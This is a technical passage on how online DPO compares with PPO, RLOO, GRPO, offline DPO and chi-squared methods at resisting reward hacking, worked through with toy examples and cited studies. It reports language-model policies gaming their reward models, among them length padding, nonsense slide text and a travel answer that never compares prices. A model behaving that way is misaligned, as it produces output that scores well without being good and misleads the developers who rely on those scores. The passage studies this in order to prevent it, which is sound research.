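As a pair's margin βΔ grows, its weight falls. If each update increases the margin in proportion to the current weight, reaching a margin of 4 takes about seven times as many updates as reaching 2, and reaching 8 takes about fifty times as many as reaching 4. An error in one label therefore changes the policy quickly at first and then hardly at all.

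This works well when training keeps reusing the same pair. But online DPO uses new pairs at every step, and Δ measures only the difference between the two answers in the current pair, not how far the policy has already moved.

Saturation is weaker with fresh pairs, the main selling point of online DPO, than with a fixed dataset. Suppose that padding has lengthened the average answer from 200 words to 400 during training, and that the policy's log-probability relative to the reference model is now 0.05 higher for each extra word. An old pair with answers of 200 and 400 words would have Δ = 10 and a weight of 0.027, a little over half of the original 0.05. A fresh pair might have answers of 360 and 440 words, which gives Δ = 4 and a weight of 0.040. The weight falls less because both fresh answers contain most of the padding, and the padding they share doesn't affect Δ. The update therefore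 still pushes the policy substantially towards longer answers.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, can further weaken any protection that comes from shrinking gradients, because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. If all the gradients shrink together, the division largely cancels the change and the policy keeps moving at much the same speed. A small constant in the denominator, called epsilon, limits this effect. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge suddenly, and found that a larger epsilon made this less common. They suggest that with a very small epsilon, Adam makes nearly constant updates even when the true gradient is close to zero, so the updates become noisy.

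Saturation also doesn't help when the policy ranks a pair correctly and the reward model ranks it incorrectly, because a label that contradicts the policy's ranking gets more weight as the policy's margin between the two responses grows.

RLOO also saturates when its reward includes the KL penalty, because it stops widening the margin once the margin equals the reward gap. If an error creates a reward gap of one point, RLOO stops at a margin of 1, whereas hard-label DPO still has a weight of 0.027 there and keeps widening the margin.

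Developers can also build saturation into the reward. Fu and colleagues replace PPO's reward with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of an answer written by the reference model. One extra point adds 0.23 to this reward when an answer scores level with the reference answer, but only 0.01 when it is already four points ahead. Because the reference model does not change, the reward flattens as total progress since the start of training grows. Online DPO compares two current answers and does not measure total progress, so PPO with a bounded reward may saturate more reliably.

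GRPO can undo the effect. If two answers have shaped rewards of 0.982 and 0.993, dividing by their standard deviation still gives advantages of −1 and +1. Fu and colleagues did find that their method helped less under GRPO than under PPO, but their explanation is that it mainly steadies PPO's value function, which GRPO doesn't have.

### The reference model holds differences in place

PPO, RLOO and GRPO apply the KL penalty as a separate term, which a developer can weaken or remove. Online DPO includes the reference model's log-probabilities in Δ, so when a label goes against the policy's drift from the reference model, the update corrects that drift more strongly.

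The loss depends only on Δ, the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, log(π/π_ref). Suppose one policy's two fresh answers have log-ratios of +5 and −5, and another's have +40 and +30. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the policy's own answers, so the mean of each pair is a rough estimate of it, 0 for the first policy and 35 for the second. The second policy has probably drifted much further, yet Δ is 10 in both cases, so the loss and the weight are identical.

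This objection has less force for online training. Two-sample RLOO also uses only the difference between log-ratios, but its updates still follow the gradient of the full KL penalty when averaged over fresh pairs. This is because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own answers, so subtracting the part common to both answers leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Soft-label DPO behaves roughly the same way while margins and reward gaps are small, because σ is nearly linear near zero.

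With hard labels, the update on an individual pair always pushes the policy towards the winner, with no such balancing force. The reference model can slow this, but it pulls the policy back only if the labels on other pairs push in the opposite direction, and few do when the reward model has a consistent bias.

Staying close to the reference model is also a limited safeguard. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove this for DPO on a fixed dataset, using a toy problem with three possible answers. The data cover the best answer well but include a poor one only once or so, and the poor answer can win its comparison by chance. With a probability of at least about 10%, DPO ends up more than 0.15 below the best available policy on a reward scale from 0 to 1. This holds for every β, even though the best policy lies within a bounded KL divergence of the reference model.

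Fresh sampling only partly protects against reward hacking. If the policy starts to produce an overrated answer more often, the reward model scores it again. A different labeller might correct the first score, but a frozen reward model that scores one answer at a time gives the same text the same score every time. Resampling can average out errors that vary with wording, but not errors about a whole class of answers.

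### The policy can unlearn its own bad habits

If the policy develops a new fault during training, such as ending every reply with an irrelevant question, a fixed dataset may contain no pair that discourages it. In online DPO, the fault shows up in the policy's samples. The reward model can give an answer with the fault the lower score in its pair, and the next update makes that answer less likely.

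A pair of answers can correct a fault only if one answer has it and the other doesn't. If the fault appears independently in half of the policy's answers, half of random pairs meet this condition, but if it appears in 99%, only about 2% do. Sampling eight answers and pairing the best with the worst helps, because at least one of the eight will lack the fault about 8% of the time. Correction therefore works best early, before nearly every answer has the fault.

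The other requirement, that the fault lower the score, is harder to meet, because reward hacking consists of faults that raise it. Fu and colleagues give examples from PPO runs. One policy, asked for slides about chip design in aerospace and defence, produced a meaningless string of technical and cosmic-sounding words. Another, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean holiday with a trip to Las Vegas, wrote at length about beaches and water sports without comparing any prices. If a reward model ranks such answers above honest ones, online DPO labels them as winners and trains the policy to write more of them. Fresh sampling then speeds up the hack, because each update makes such answers more common in the next batch.

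Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO with Athene-RM-8B, an openly available learned reward model, and saw answers grow longer over time. They attribute the growth to the policy exploiting the reward model's bias towards length. Fresh pairs didn't correct the problem because the reward model favoured longer answers.

Where correction does work, reinforcement learning gets it too. GRPO also lowers the probability of answers that score below their group's mean, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) notes. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) makes the connection to DPO precise for rewards of 0 or 1. Leaving clipping aside, if m of K answers succeed and n fail, the GRPO gradient is

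(√(mn) / K) · [average of ∇ log π over successes − average of ∇ log π over failures]

This is a positively weighted sum of winner-minus-loser terms, each with the same form as a DPO update. The two methods differ in how heavily they weight each pair, but both push down the probability of responses the scorer marks as failures.

### Errors common to both answers cancel

If a reward model overrates every answer to a medical question by three points, two answers that deserve 1 and 2 get 4 and 5. The second answer still scores one point higher, so neither a hard nor a soft label changes.

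Offsets like this are common because the Bradley-Terry loss uses only score differences between answers to the same prompt, so a reward model's training doesn't put its scores for different prompts on one scale. An algorithm that used raw scores would waste much of each update on these offsets, raising the probability of both medical answers just because answers to that prompt get high scores.

RLOO and GRPO remove the offset just as completely, because they subtract the average score of other answers to the same prompt. PPO removes it only to the extent that its value function predicts the high scores of medical prompts. That prediction can be poor, especially when rewards grow large, and subtracting the score of a reference answer removes the offset more directly.

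The errors that cancel are also mostly harmless. The policy doesn't choose its prompts, so it can't raise its reward by steering towards medical questions, and adding a constant to every answer's score leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Removing that constant makes training less noisy. A policy can exploit only errors that favour one answer to a prompt over another, and these survive the subtraction because they affect the two scores differently. For example, a length bias cancels only when both answers are equally long.

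Rescaling doesn't remove these errors either. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO's normalisation preserves the order of the scores within a group, so a hacked answer that scores higher than an honest one also gets a higher advantage. A hard label preserves that order too.

The table sets out what each mechanism needs and whether PPO or GRPO could get the same benefit from bounded or normalised rewards.

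| Mechanism | Condition | Same benefit for PPO or GRPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded influence | The reward model's errors are large and rare; soft labels are needed to keep near-ties from getting full weight | Largely. A sigmoid reward caps outliers in PPO. GRPO has an identical cap with two answers and a looser one in larger groups, but it also magnifies near-ties. |
| Saturation | Pairs recur with growing margins, and the optimiser lets small gradients produce small updates | Yes for PPO, and perhaps more reliably, if the reward flattens relative to a fixed reference answer. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo it. |
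| Anchoring | The reference model stays fixed, and some labels oppose the drift | No. Changing the reward's scale does not tie the policy to a reference model; PPO and GRPO need their KL penalty for that. |
| Correcting the policy's own faults | The fault varies between samples and lowers the score | Yes, without any change to the reward, because both train on fresh answers. |
| Cancelling shared errors | The error is the same for both answers to a prompt | Yes for GRPO, which subtracts the group mean. Approximately for PPO, through its value function or by subtracting a reference answer's score. |

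## Where does training end up if it runs to convergence?

With soft labels, online DPO and KL-regularised reinforcement learning have the same end point, which is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the learned reward, including its errors. With hard labels, online DPO has no such end point and keeps moving towards whichever answer the reward model ranks highest. The properties of single updates that might slow reward hacking therefore don't change the end point of soft-label training, and hard labels lead to a worse outcome.

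### Soft labels lead to the policy that reinforcement learning seeks

Suppose a frozen reward model r scores answers one at a time and labels each pair with the probability p = σ(r₁ − r₂). Suppose also that the policy can represent any distribution over answers and that every answer has some chance of being sampled. The end point then follows in three steps.

1. For one pair, the soft-label loss is lowest where the update reaches zero, at σ(βΔ) = p. Since p = σ(r₁ − r₂), this means βΔ = r₁ − r₂.
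2. βΔ is the gap between the two implicit rewards. For every pair to reach its minimum at once, the implicit reward has to equal the learned reward up to a constant c that all answers to the prompt share: β log(π/π_ref) = r + c.
3. Solving for the policy gives π = π_ref · exp(r/β) · exp(c/β). The probabilities must add up to one, which forces exp(c/β) = 1/Z. This is π\*, the solution of the KL-regularised objective.

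π\* minimises the loss on each pair separately, so it also minimises any weighted average of those losses. It therefore remains a minimiser even as online DPO changes which pairs it samples. Once the policy reaches π\*, the update is zero on every pair.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024) proves the same result for a finite set of answers. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, π\* is the only stationary point of online DPO that gives every answer some probability. The restriction is needed because a policy that gives an answer zero probability never samples it, so training can't correct the omission. The result shows that training can settle at π\*, but doesn't prove that it gets there.

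Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) give a different proof of the equivalence in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*. They show that the RLHF and DPO versions of a more elaborate objective have the same solution, both offline and online. Plain RLHF and DPO are a special case.

None of these proofs requires r to be correct. If the preferences come from people, π\* reflects what people want. If they come from a frozen reward model, π\* reflects that model's scores, errors included, just as it does under PPO or RLOO. (GRPO aims at something slightly different, because dividing rewards by their standard deviation in effect gives each prompt its own β.)

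### Hard labels have no resting place

With a hard label, the push on a pair never stops, so a larger margin always lowers the loss.

No policy minimises the loss if the reward model ranks the answers without ties. Given any policy that gives every answer some probability, we can multiply each answer's probability by exp(t·k), where k is the number of answers it beats and t is any positive number, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. In every pair, the winner's log-probability margin over the loser grows by at least t, so the loss falls. We can repeat this step indefinitely, lowering the loss each time. The loss approaches zero only as every winner becomes infinitely more likely than every answer it beats, which leaves all the probability on the answer the reward model ranks highest.

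β doesn't prevent this. It affects how quickly the updates shrink as the margins grow, but the limit is the same for every β. Calandriello and colleagues mention the danger in their background discussion, where they warn that DPO may be under-regularised and converge to deterministic choices.

Human labels are also hard, but they don't have this effect if annotators disagree. If 73% of annotators prefer one answer, repeated labels average to a soft label of 0.73. A frozen scalar reward model gives the same answer the higher score every time, however small the difference, so repeated labels for that answer average to 1.

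### Three answers and one error

In this example, a prompt has three possible answers. A is good, B is mediocre and C is worthless, but the reward model gives C its highest score.

| Answer | Reference probability | True value | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 3 |

The reward model is right about 99% of what the reference model writes. The end points for different values of β are:

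| Policy | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average learned score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.825 | 0.795 |
| Soft labels, β = 2 | 0.645 | 0.326 | 0.029 | 0.895 | 0.808 |
| Soft labels, β = 1 | 0.659 | 0.260 | 0.081 | 1.032 | 0.789 |
| Soft labels, β = 0.5 | 0.465 | 0.111 | 0.423 | 1.791 | 0.521 |
| Soft labels, β = 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 0.000 |
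| Hard labels, any β | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

For β = 2, C's weight is multiplied by exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which turns 0.01 into 0.045. The weights of A and B become 0.989 and 0.501. Dividing by the total of 1.535 gives the shares in the table.

As β falls, the learned score keeps rising, while the true value rises slightly and then falls sharply. This is the over-optimisation curve from the gold-reward experiments, but here it comes from the exact optimum, without any training. The gain in true value from 0.795 to 0.808 is about the largest that any β achieves. If C had its correct score of 0, the true value at β = 0.5 would be 0.902 instead of 0.521.

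The soft-label rows apply to both online DPO and KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The last row applies only to hard-label DPO, which is the usual form of online DPO, so at convergence that form does worse here than RLOO with β = 2.

### How sampling finds the error

Training can only reward C after the policy has written it. C appears in about 2% of random pairs from the reference model (1 − 0.99²) and in about 8% of groups of eight (1 − 0.99⁸). If training pairs the highest-scoring answer in each group with the lowest-scoring, C is preferred almost every time it appears. Training with groups of eight therefore encounters this error about four times as often per prompt as training with random pairs.

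The rate then rises with C's probability. At the soft-label optimum for β = 1, C has a probability of 8.1% and appears in 16% of pairs and 49% of groups of eight.

Training may never sample a much rarer exploit, so the final policy can be very different from the theoretical optimum. Suppose C's reference probability were one in a million. With β = 0.1, the soft-label optimum would still give C 99.9% of the probability, because its two-point lead over A multiplies its odds relative to A by about 485 million. But a run that draws 100,000 pairs from the reference policy has only about an 18% chance of sampling C even once.

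Rarity protects better against an isolated odd string than against a habit such as padding. A policy can reach very long answers gradually, and it samples each small increase in length often enough to learn from it.

### What fresh samples do for coverage

Coverage is how well the training data represent the answers a policy might write. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) measures it by the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). In the example, a policy that always writes C has a ratio of 100.

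They prove that offline DPO needs global coverage, meaning that this ratio stays below some bound C_glo for every possible policy. With global coverage, offline DPO falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times C_glo·√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of its implicit reward on the reference model's answers.

Without global coverage, offline DPO can fail completely. Song and colleagues construct a case with three answers, of which the reference model writes only two. DPO learns an implicit reward that is very slightly too low for both, so their probabilities add up to less than one and the remainder goes to the third answer. The loss is still almost perfect because no training pair contains the third answer. But the policy now writes something that the reference model never writes, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

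Online reinforcement learning avoids this because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so the penalty also covers answers outside the data. If the learned reward never exceeds R′ in size, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R′/β. Coverage then has to hold only for policies within that limit, a condition Song and colleagues call local coverage. The shortfall is at most a constant times C_local·√ε. This local bound is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

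Song and colleagues assume that true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards. In the online case, they allow the reward model to be frozen and imperfect, provided its scores are bounded and its average error on the reference model's answers is small. The coverage ratio limits how much that error can grow as the policy moves. In the example, the reward model overrates the reference model's answers by only 0.03 points on average. At the soft-label optimum, the average overrating rises to 0.09 points for β = 2, 0.24 for β = 1 and 1.27 for β = 0.5.

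Song and colleagues' theorem compares reinforcement learning with offline DPO, and they leave methods that label fresh answers, such as online DPO, to future work. They still say the result explains why online methods are less prone to reward hacking in practice. The bound should apply to soft-label online DPO if training converges, because it has the same optimum as reinforcement learning, but it doesn't apply to hard labels. In the three-answer example, hard-label training ends at a KL divergence of log 100, about 4.6, whether β is 0.1 or 10.

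They also tested how much of the benefit comes from fresh samples alone. Their algorithm, HyPO, runs DPO on a fixed dataset and adds a KL penalty measured on new, unlabelled answers from the policy. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44% to 51%. Part of the benefit of online data therefore requires no reward model, so it carries no risk of exploiting one.

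### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

The coverage ratio can be large even when the KL divergence is small. KL is an average of log(π/π_ref), and both the averaging and the logarithm can reduce the effect of a large change in a rare answer's probability. A policy could raise that probability from about 2 in a million to 5%, a factor of roughly 22,000, and still have a KL divergence below 0.5. Song and colleagues acknowledge this, so they have to assume that the local coverage constant is reasonably small.

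*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference model's answers. Squaring the ratio heavily penalises large relative increases in probability, even for rare answers.

The choice of this particular penalty follows from how reward errors spread. The average error under the new policy equals the average of (π/π_ref × error) under the reference model. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most

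√(average of (π/π_ref)²) × √(average of error²)

with both averages taken over the reference model's answers. The second factor is the reward model's error where it had data. The first depends only on the chi-squared divergence, which therefore limits how badly the reward model's accuracy can deteriorate as the policy moves. For β = 0.5 in the example, the formula gives a limit of 1.28, and the actual average error is 1.27.

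Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces the implicit reward β log z, where z = π/π_ref, with β(z + log z). The log z term keeps the usual KL penalty, which the derivation needs, and the z term adds the chi-squared penalty. If rewards range from 0 to R, the optimal policy can increase an answer's probability by a factor of up to about exp(R/β) under KL alone, but only about 1 + R/β with the extra term. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11.

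Applied to the three answers and their flawed scores, the combined penalty gives these end points:

| β | Share of C, KL alone | True value, KL alone | Share of C, with chi-squared | True value, with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.808 | 0.016 | 0.805 |
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.789 | 0.023 | 0.813 |
| 0.5 | 0.423 | 0.521 | 0.039 | 0.827 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.187 | 0.807 |

At β = 2, the added penalty makes the result slightly worse because it also holds back A. At smaller values of β, it keeps most of the improvement that is lost with KL alone. This is the most favourable kind of case, since the reward model is wrong only about a rare answer. If the reward model overrated B, which the reference model writes 39% of the time, a policy could more than double B's share before either penalty became large.

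Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for χPO, but only for offline training. They assume that the reference model generated the answer pairs, that labels follow true Bradley-Terry preferences, that both the true and implicit rewards are bounded, and that the policy class contains the optimum. With enough pairs, χPO then performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. Offline DPO lacks this property. In a four-answer example where two rare answers happen to be missing from the data, no value of β gives DPO a good balance between learning too little and relying on a wrong reward.

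That theorem covers errors that come from having a limited number of honest labels, but not a bias that every label shares. In their three-answer proof, Rashidinejad and Tian drop the assumption about who wrote the pairs and find that χPO fails along with DPO when β is at most 1/3. Developers often train a reward model on answers from other language models, so the same mismatch can arise in online DPO even though the policy writes its own pairs.

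Huang and colleagues credit online methods with reducing over-optimisation, but they mean methods that use new human or AI feedback to improve the reward model during training, instead of leaving it frozen. The difference also affects exploration. Chen and colleagues describe online algorithms that deliberately seek out unfamiliar answers, which makes sense if the labels on those answers are accurate. The same strategy would also find a frozen reward model's errors faster.

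### Online IPO and the Nash equilibrium

When a pairwise reward model's preferences are circular, no set of scores r reproduces its labels, and the proof for soft labels no longer applies. Calandriello and colleagues study an alternative that doesn't need scores. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the DPO loss with

(Δ − 1/(2τ))²

where τ plays a role similar to β. The loss asks for a fixed margin and penalises overshooting as well as falling short. For a single pair whose first answer wins with probability p, the best margin is (p − ½)/τ. Even a certain winner stops at 1/(2τ), so hard labels no longer push the margin to infinity.

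Online IPO applies this loss to fresh pairs from the policy. Calandriello and colleagues show that it settles where

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π)/τ)

P(y beats π) is the probability that the preference model prefers y to a random answer from the policy π. The policy at convergence is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy. A player's payoff is the probability that the preference model prefers their answer, minus a KL penalty on their own policy, plus the same penalty on their opponent's. At the equilibrium, neither player can increase their payoff by switching policies. The average online IPO update points in the same direction as the update from self-play, in which a policy improves against a copy of itself.

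Online DPO generally does not converge to the Nash equilibrium. With only two possible answers, the equilibrium is a stationary point of online DPO only if the preference is exactly 50/50. If p is the probability that the first answer is preferred, and Δ is the first answer's log-ratio of policy to reference probability minus the second's, then soft-label DPO sets βΔ to log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.2 for p = 0.9 and 6.9 for p = 0.999. Online IPO sets τΔ to p − ½, which is 0.4 and 0.499 for the same two values of p.

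The Nash result holds for any preference function in which P(y beats y′) and P(y′ beats y) add up to one. It doesn't assume that the preferences are accurate, and Calandriello and colleagues use a trained preference model in their experiments. The equilibrium therefore reflects that model's preferences, which may differ from people's. An absurdly high learned score has limited influence because a probability can't exceed 1, so no answer's odds against another can grow by more than a factor of exp(1/τ). But this limit is loose when τ is small. If the three answers from the example are compared using soft preferences from their learned scores, C's equilibrium share is about 5% for τ = 0.25 and about 35% for τ = 0.1.

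On a summarisation task, a language-model judge preferred online IPO's summaries to online DPO's 61% of the time. Both methods used a 770-million-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter preference model. The result favours IPO's loss on this one task, but it doesn't show whether the gain came from less exploitation of the preference model. It also doesn't test the equilibrium directly, because each policy was the best of the checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps during a 30,000-step run.

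### Protection has to come from the path

Soft-label online DPO converges to the same policy as KL-regularised reinforcement learning, and hard-label DPO converges to a worse one. Any advantage of online DPO over reinforcement learning must therefore arise before convergence, and it lasts only if training stops early enough.

The three-answer example shows how the training paths can differ. For a toy policy with one adjustable logit per answer, the average first update of two-sample RLOO on random pairs slightly raises the probability of C, because C rarely wins but does so by 2 or 2.5 points. The same update under hard-label DPO slightly lowers it, because every win has the same weight. A beats B in 47% of pairs and C wins in only 2%, so part of A's gain in probability comes from C.

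This advantage is temporary. As B becomes rare, A wins fewer comparisons, while C still wins every comparison with A. C's share then starts to recover, and eventually the policy writes only C. If the developer stopped training early, the policy would write more of A and less of C than the reference model does. Real language models share weights between answers, so the timing could be quite different, and the toy calculation can't show how long the safe period lasts.

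Developers can't reliably use the learned reward to decide when to stop training either. At the soft-label end points in the example, the learned reward keeps rising as β falls, even where the true value drops from 0.808 to zero. So developers need a gold reward to choose the stopping point.

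## Is it safer than direct preference optimisation on a fixed dataset?

Online DPO protects against one failure of offline DPO but adds another. On a fixed dataset, DPO can shift probability to unlabelled answers, and no training pair corrects this. Fresh sampling brings those answers into the training pairs, but the learned reward model that ranks them may not have been trained on anything similar. Human raters clearly preferred online DPO to offline DPO when a strong language model ranked the pairs. There is much less evidence for online DPO with a frozen reward model.

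### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Offline DPO can over-optimise even though it doesn't use a separate reward model, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on preference pairs without first fitting a reward model. The researchers tested DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC uses the loss max(0, 1 − βΔ), so a preference pair stops contributing to the gradient once its βΔ reaches 1.

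The researchers trained Pythia models, an open family from 2023, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used seven values of β to vary how far the models could move from the reference model. GPT-4 then compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out posts, and the win rate served as the gold reward.

For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a small β, most policies peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse as they moved further from the reference model. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to get worse almost immediately. IPO declined least, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. These models are small and old, and the larger ones got worse by less, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

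The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But their best-of-n curve, a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, fits about as well. The data are therefore stronger evidence of the rise and fall in win rates than of any exact formula.

The usual training statistics don't reveal the decline. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate. A length penalty didn't prevent over-optimisation, so padding can't be the whole explanation.

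### Where the probability goes

The DPO loss depends only on Δ, so a policy can lower both answers' probabilities without increasing the loss, as long as the loser's falls more. In this example, policies P and Q have the same loss on the pair, although Q has moved most of its probability to other answers. The KL divergence is calculated with all the other answers grouped as one.

| | Winner | Loser | All other answers | Δ | KL divergence |
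|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy P | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2.2 | 0.29 |
| Policy Q | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 1.18 |

If the other answers never appear in the dataset, the loss does not favour P over Q. Song and colleagues give the extreme case, a policy that writes something the reference model never writes. Rafailov and colleagues prove that infinitely many policies can reach the lowest loss while giving probability to unseen answers. They assume that every prompt has some answer missing from the data and that the pairs leave the probabilities of the labelled answers partly undetermined, which can happen when preferences conflict.

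They also tested a toy problem in which a small recurrent network chose one of three actions at each step. They trained it on three demonstrations, then on a single preference with β set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences that were absent from the data. Repeated DPO runs gave noisy results, which makes sense if the loss doesn't determine where the probability goes.

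Some loss of probability on the preferred answers is unavoidable. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on these answers first, so they resemble its own. The average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference model's answers is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start of training and negative once the policy differs from the reference model. In the Pythia experiments, win rates at first improved as the preferred answers became less likely, and fell only after the probability of those answers had dropped further.

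Training on one answer can also change the probability of others because they share the same weights. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one gradient step on a single pair. The preferred answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely, while an answer similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many preferred answers became less likely, which they attribute partly to updates on one answer affecting others with related meanings.

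Online DPO can correct this drift if the reward model ranks the bad answers low. Policy Q writes one of the other answers 90% of the time, so 99% of its fresh pairs contain at least one.

### Reweighting the old pairs

Fresh sampling takes a lot of compute, so some researchers have tried to imitate it with fixed data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier comparison by Tang and colleagues, which found over-optimisation in both online and offline training, with a larger decline offline. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the difference. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the restraint built into the loss stops working on old data.

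When Δ is small, the DPO loss is approximately

log 2 − βΔ/2 + β²Δ²/8

The second term favours a wider margin between winner and loser, and the third, the squared term, penalises large margins. The squared term acts on average like the KL penalty in RLOO when the pairs are fresh, but not when the reference model wrote them and the policy has since moved. P and Q have the same squared term, but Q's KL divergence is four times as large as P's.

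The proposed remedy is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution using samples from another. It multiplies the loss on each pair by

[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] · [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

The method gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to generate. This weighting assumes that the reference model generated the dataset. The weight is a product that can become enormous for long answers, so the method caps it. The best cap in the researchers' tests was about 2.7, which is a logarithm of 1.

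In the example, the pair's weight is 0.36 under P and 0.006 under Q. The small weight greatly reduces the pair's influence on Q, but it doesn't move Q's probability back from the unlabelled answers, because the dataset contains no information about them. Nguyen and colleagues compare this effect to early stopping. During training, the average ratio of policy to reference probability fell, so fewer and fewer pairs had much influence.

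An experiment on Reddit summaries with Llama-3.2-3B used a gold reward model both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. With β = 0.01, standard direct preference optimisation and most existing fixes peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. Wrong labels can't explain this decline, because the labeller and the judge were the same model. Importance sampling avoided the decline and kept the KL divergence at about 30. χPO, the chi-squared method, also resisted over-optimisation in this setting.

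The gains were smaller on more general tasks. On a dialogue dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the judge, the new method's answers beat the dataset's chosen answers 74.0% of the time, against 71.1% for DPO and 67.2% for χPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, the new method scored 6.33%, DPO 5.81% and χPO 6.85%. The experiments did not include online DPO, so they don't show how closely reweighting matches the effect of generating fresh answers.

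The dialogue results also show that a reward model can mislead developers even if they never train against it. Length-penalised DPO had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO when judged by a reward model (83.9% against 81.8%), but a much lower one when judged by GPT-4 (58.0% against 71.1%).

### What human raters preferred

The human evaluation by Guo and colleagues gives the strongest support for online data. For the online method, they trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, and used the larger PaLM 2-L to rank its new answers during training. Offline DPO started from the same fine-tuned model but learned from existing human preference pairs.

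When Google's Gemini Pro judged summaries of Reddit posts, offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply at about 3,500 steps. Online DPO's win rate kept rising during training and overtook offline DPO's after 4,000 steps.

The researchers then asked people to compare the best version of each policy, so offline DPO's later decline didn't count against it. Three raters scored the quality of each answer from 1 to 5.

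| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better | Quality, online | Quality, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

They also compared four methods on the summaries: online DPO, offline DPO, and reinforcement learning on reward models fitted to human labels (RLHF) or AI labels (RLAIF). Raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, with ties in 26% of cases. Online DPO wrote longer answers, which raters often favour, but its answers also scored higher than the other methods' answers of similar length.

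### How much depends on the labeller

In the comparison with offline DPO, online DPO trained on fresh answers instead of old ones, and its labels came from a large language model instead of people. Either difference could explain its higher ratings.

Guo and colleagues also tried smaller labellers, which helps separate the effect of fresh answers from the effect of label quality. On summaries judged by Gemini Pro, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of comparisons when PaLM 2-L ranked the pairs, 47% when the small version did, and 36% when the extra-small version did. Fresh answers with these weaker labels did worse than old answers with human labels. But the result depends on the task and the policy. When they trained the larger PaLM 2-S for helpfulness, online DPO won 59% of the time even with the extra-small labeller.

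They also ran online DPO with the learned reward model they had used for RLAIF. This version beat RLAIF, but it won fewer than 30% of its comparisons with online DPO that used PaLM 2-L's rankings. Neither comparison was with offline DPO, so we can't assume that the raters' strong preference for online DPO would hold with a learned reward model as the labeller.

### Why stable benchmark scores are a weak test

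Kim and colleagues used a learned reward model. They started with Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter instruction-following model, and UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference pairs. They trained one policy on the original pairs. For a second, the starting model wrote 16 new answers to each prompt, and the reward model chose the new preferred answer from these and the original preferred answer. They then repeated the process from the second policy to train a third.

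The policy generated new answers only between rounds of training, and these replaced only the winning answers. The losing answers still came from the original dataset, so the method is closer to iterative DPO than to the fully online version. A policy trained this way could therefore develop a new flaw that never appears in a losing answer.

The third policy beat the first on 58.6% of prompts. For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight answers from each policy and compared each policy's highest score from the reward model. The learned reward therefore rose, but the same reward model had selected the training answers, so the win rate can't show whether true quality also rose. The researchers used four standard benchmarks to look for reward hacking.

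| Benchmark | Original pairs | One round of new winners | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
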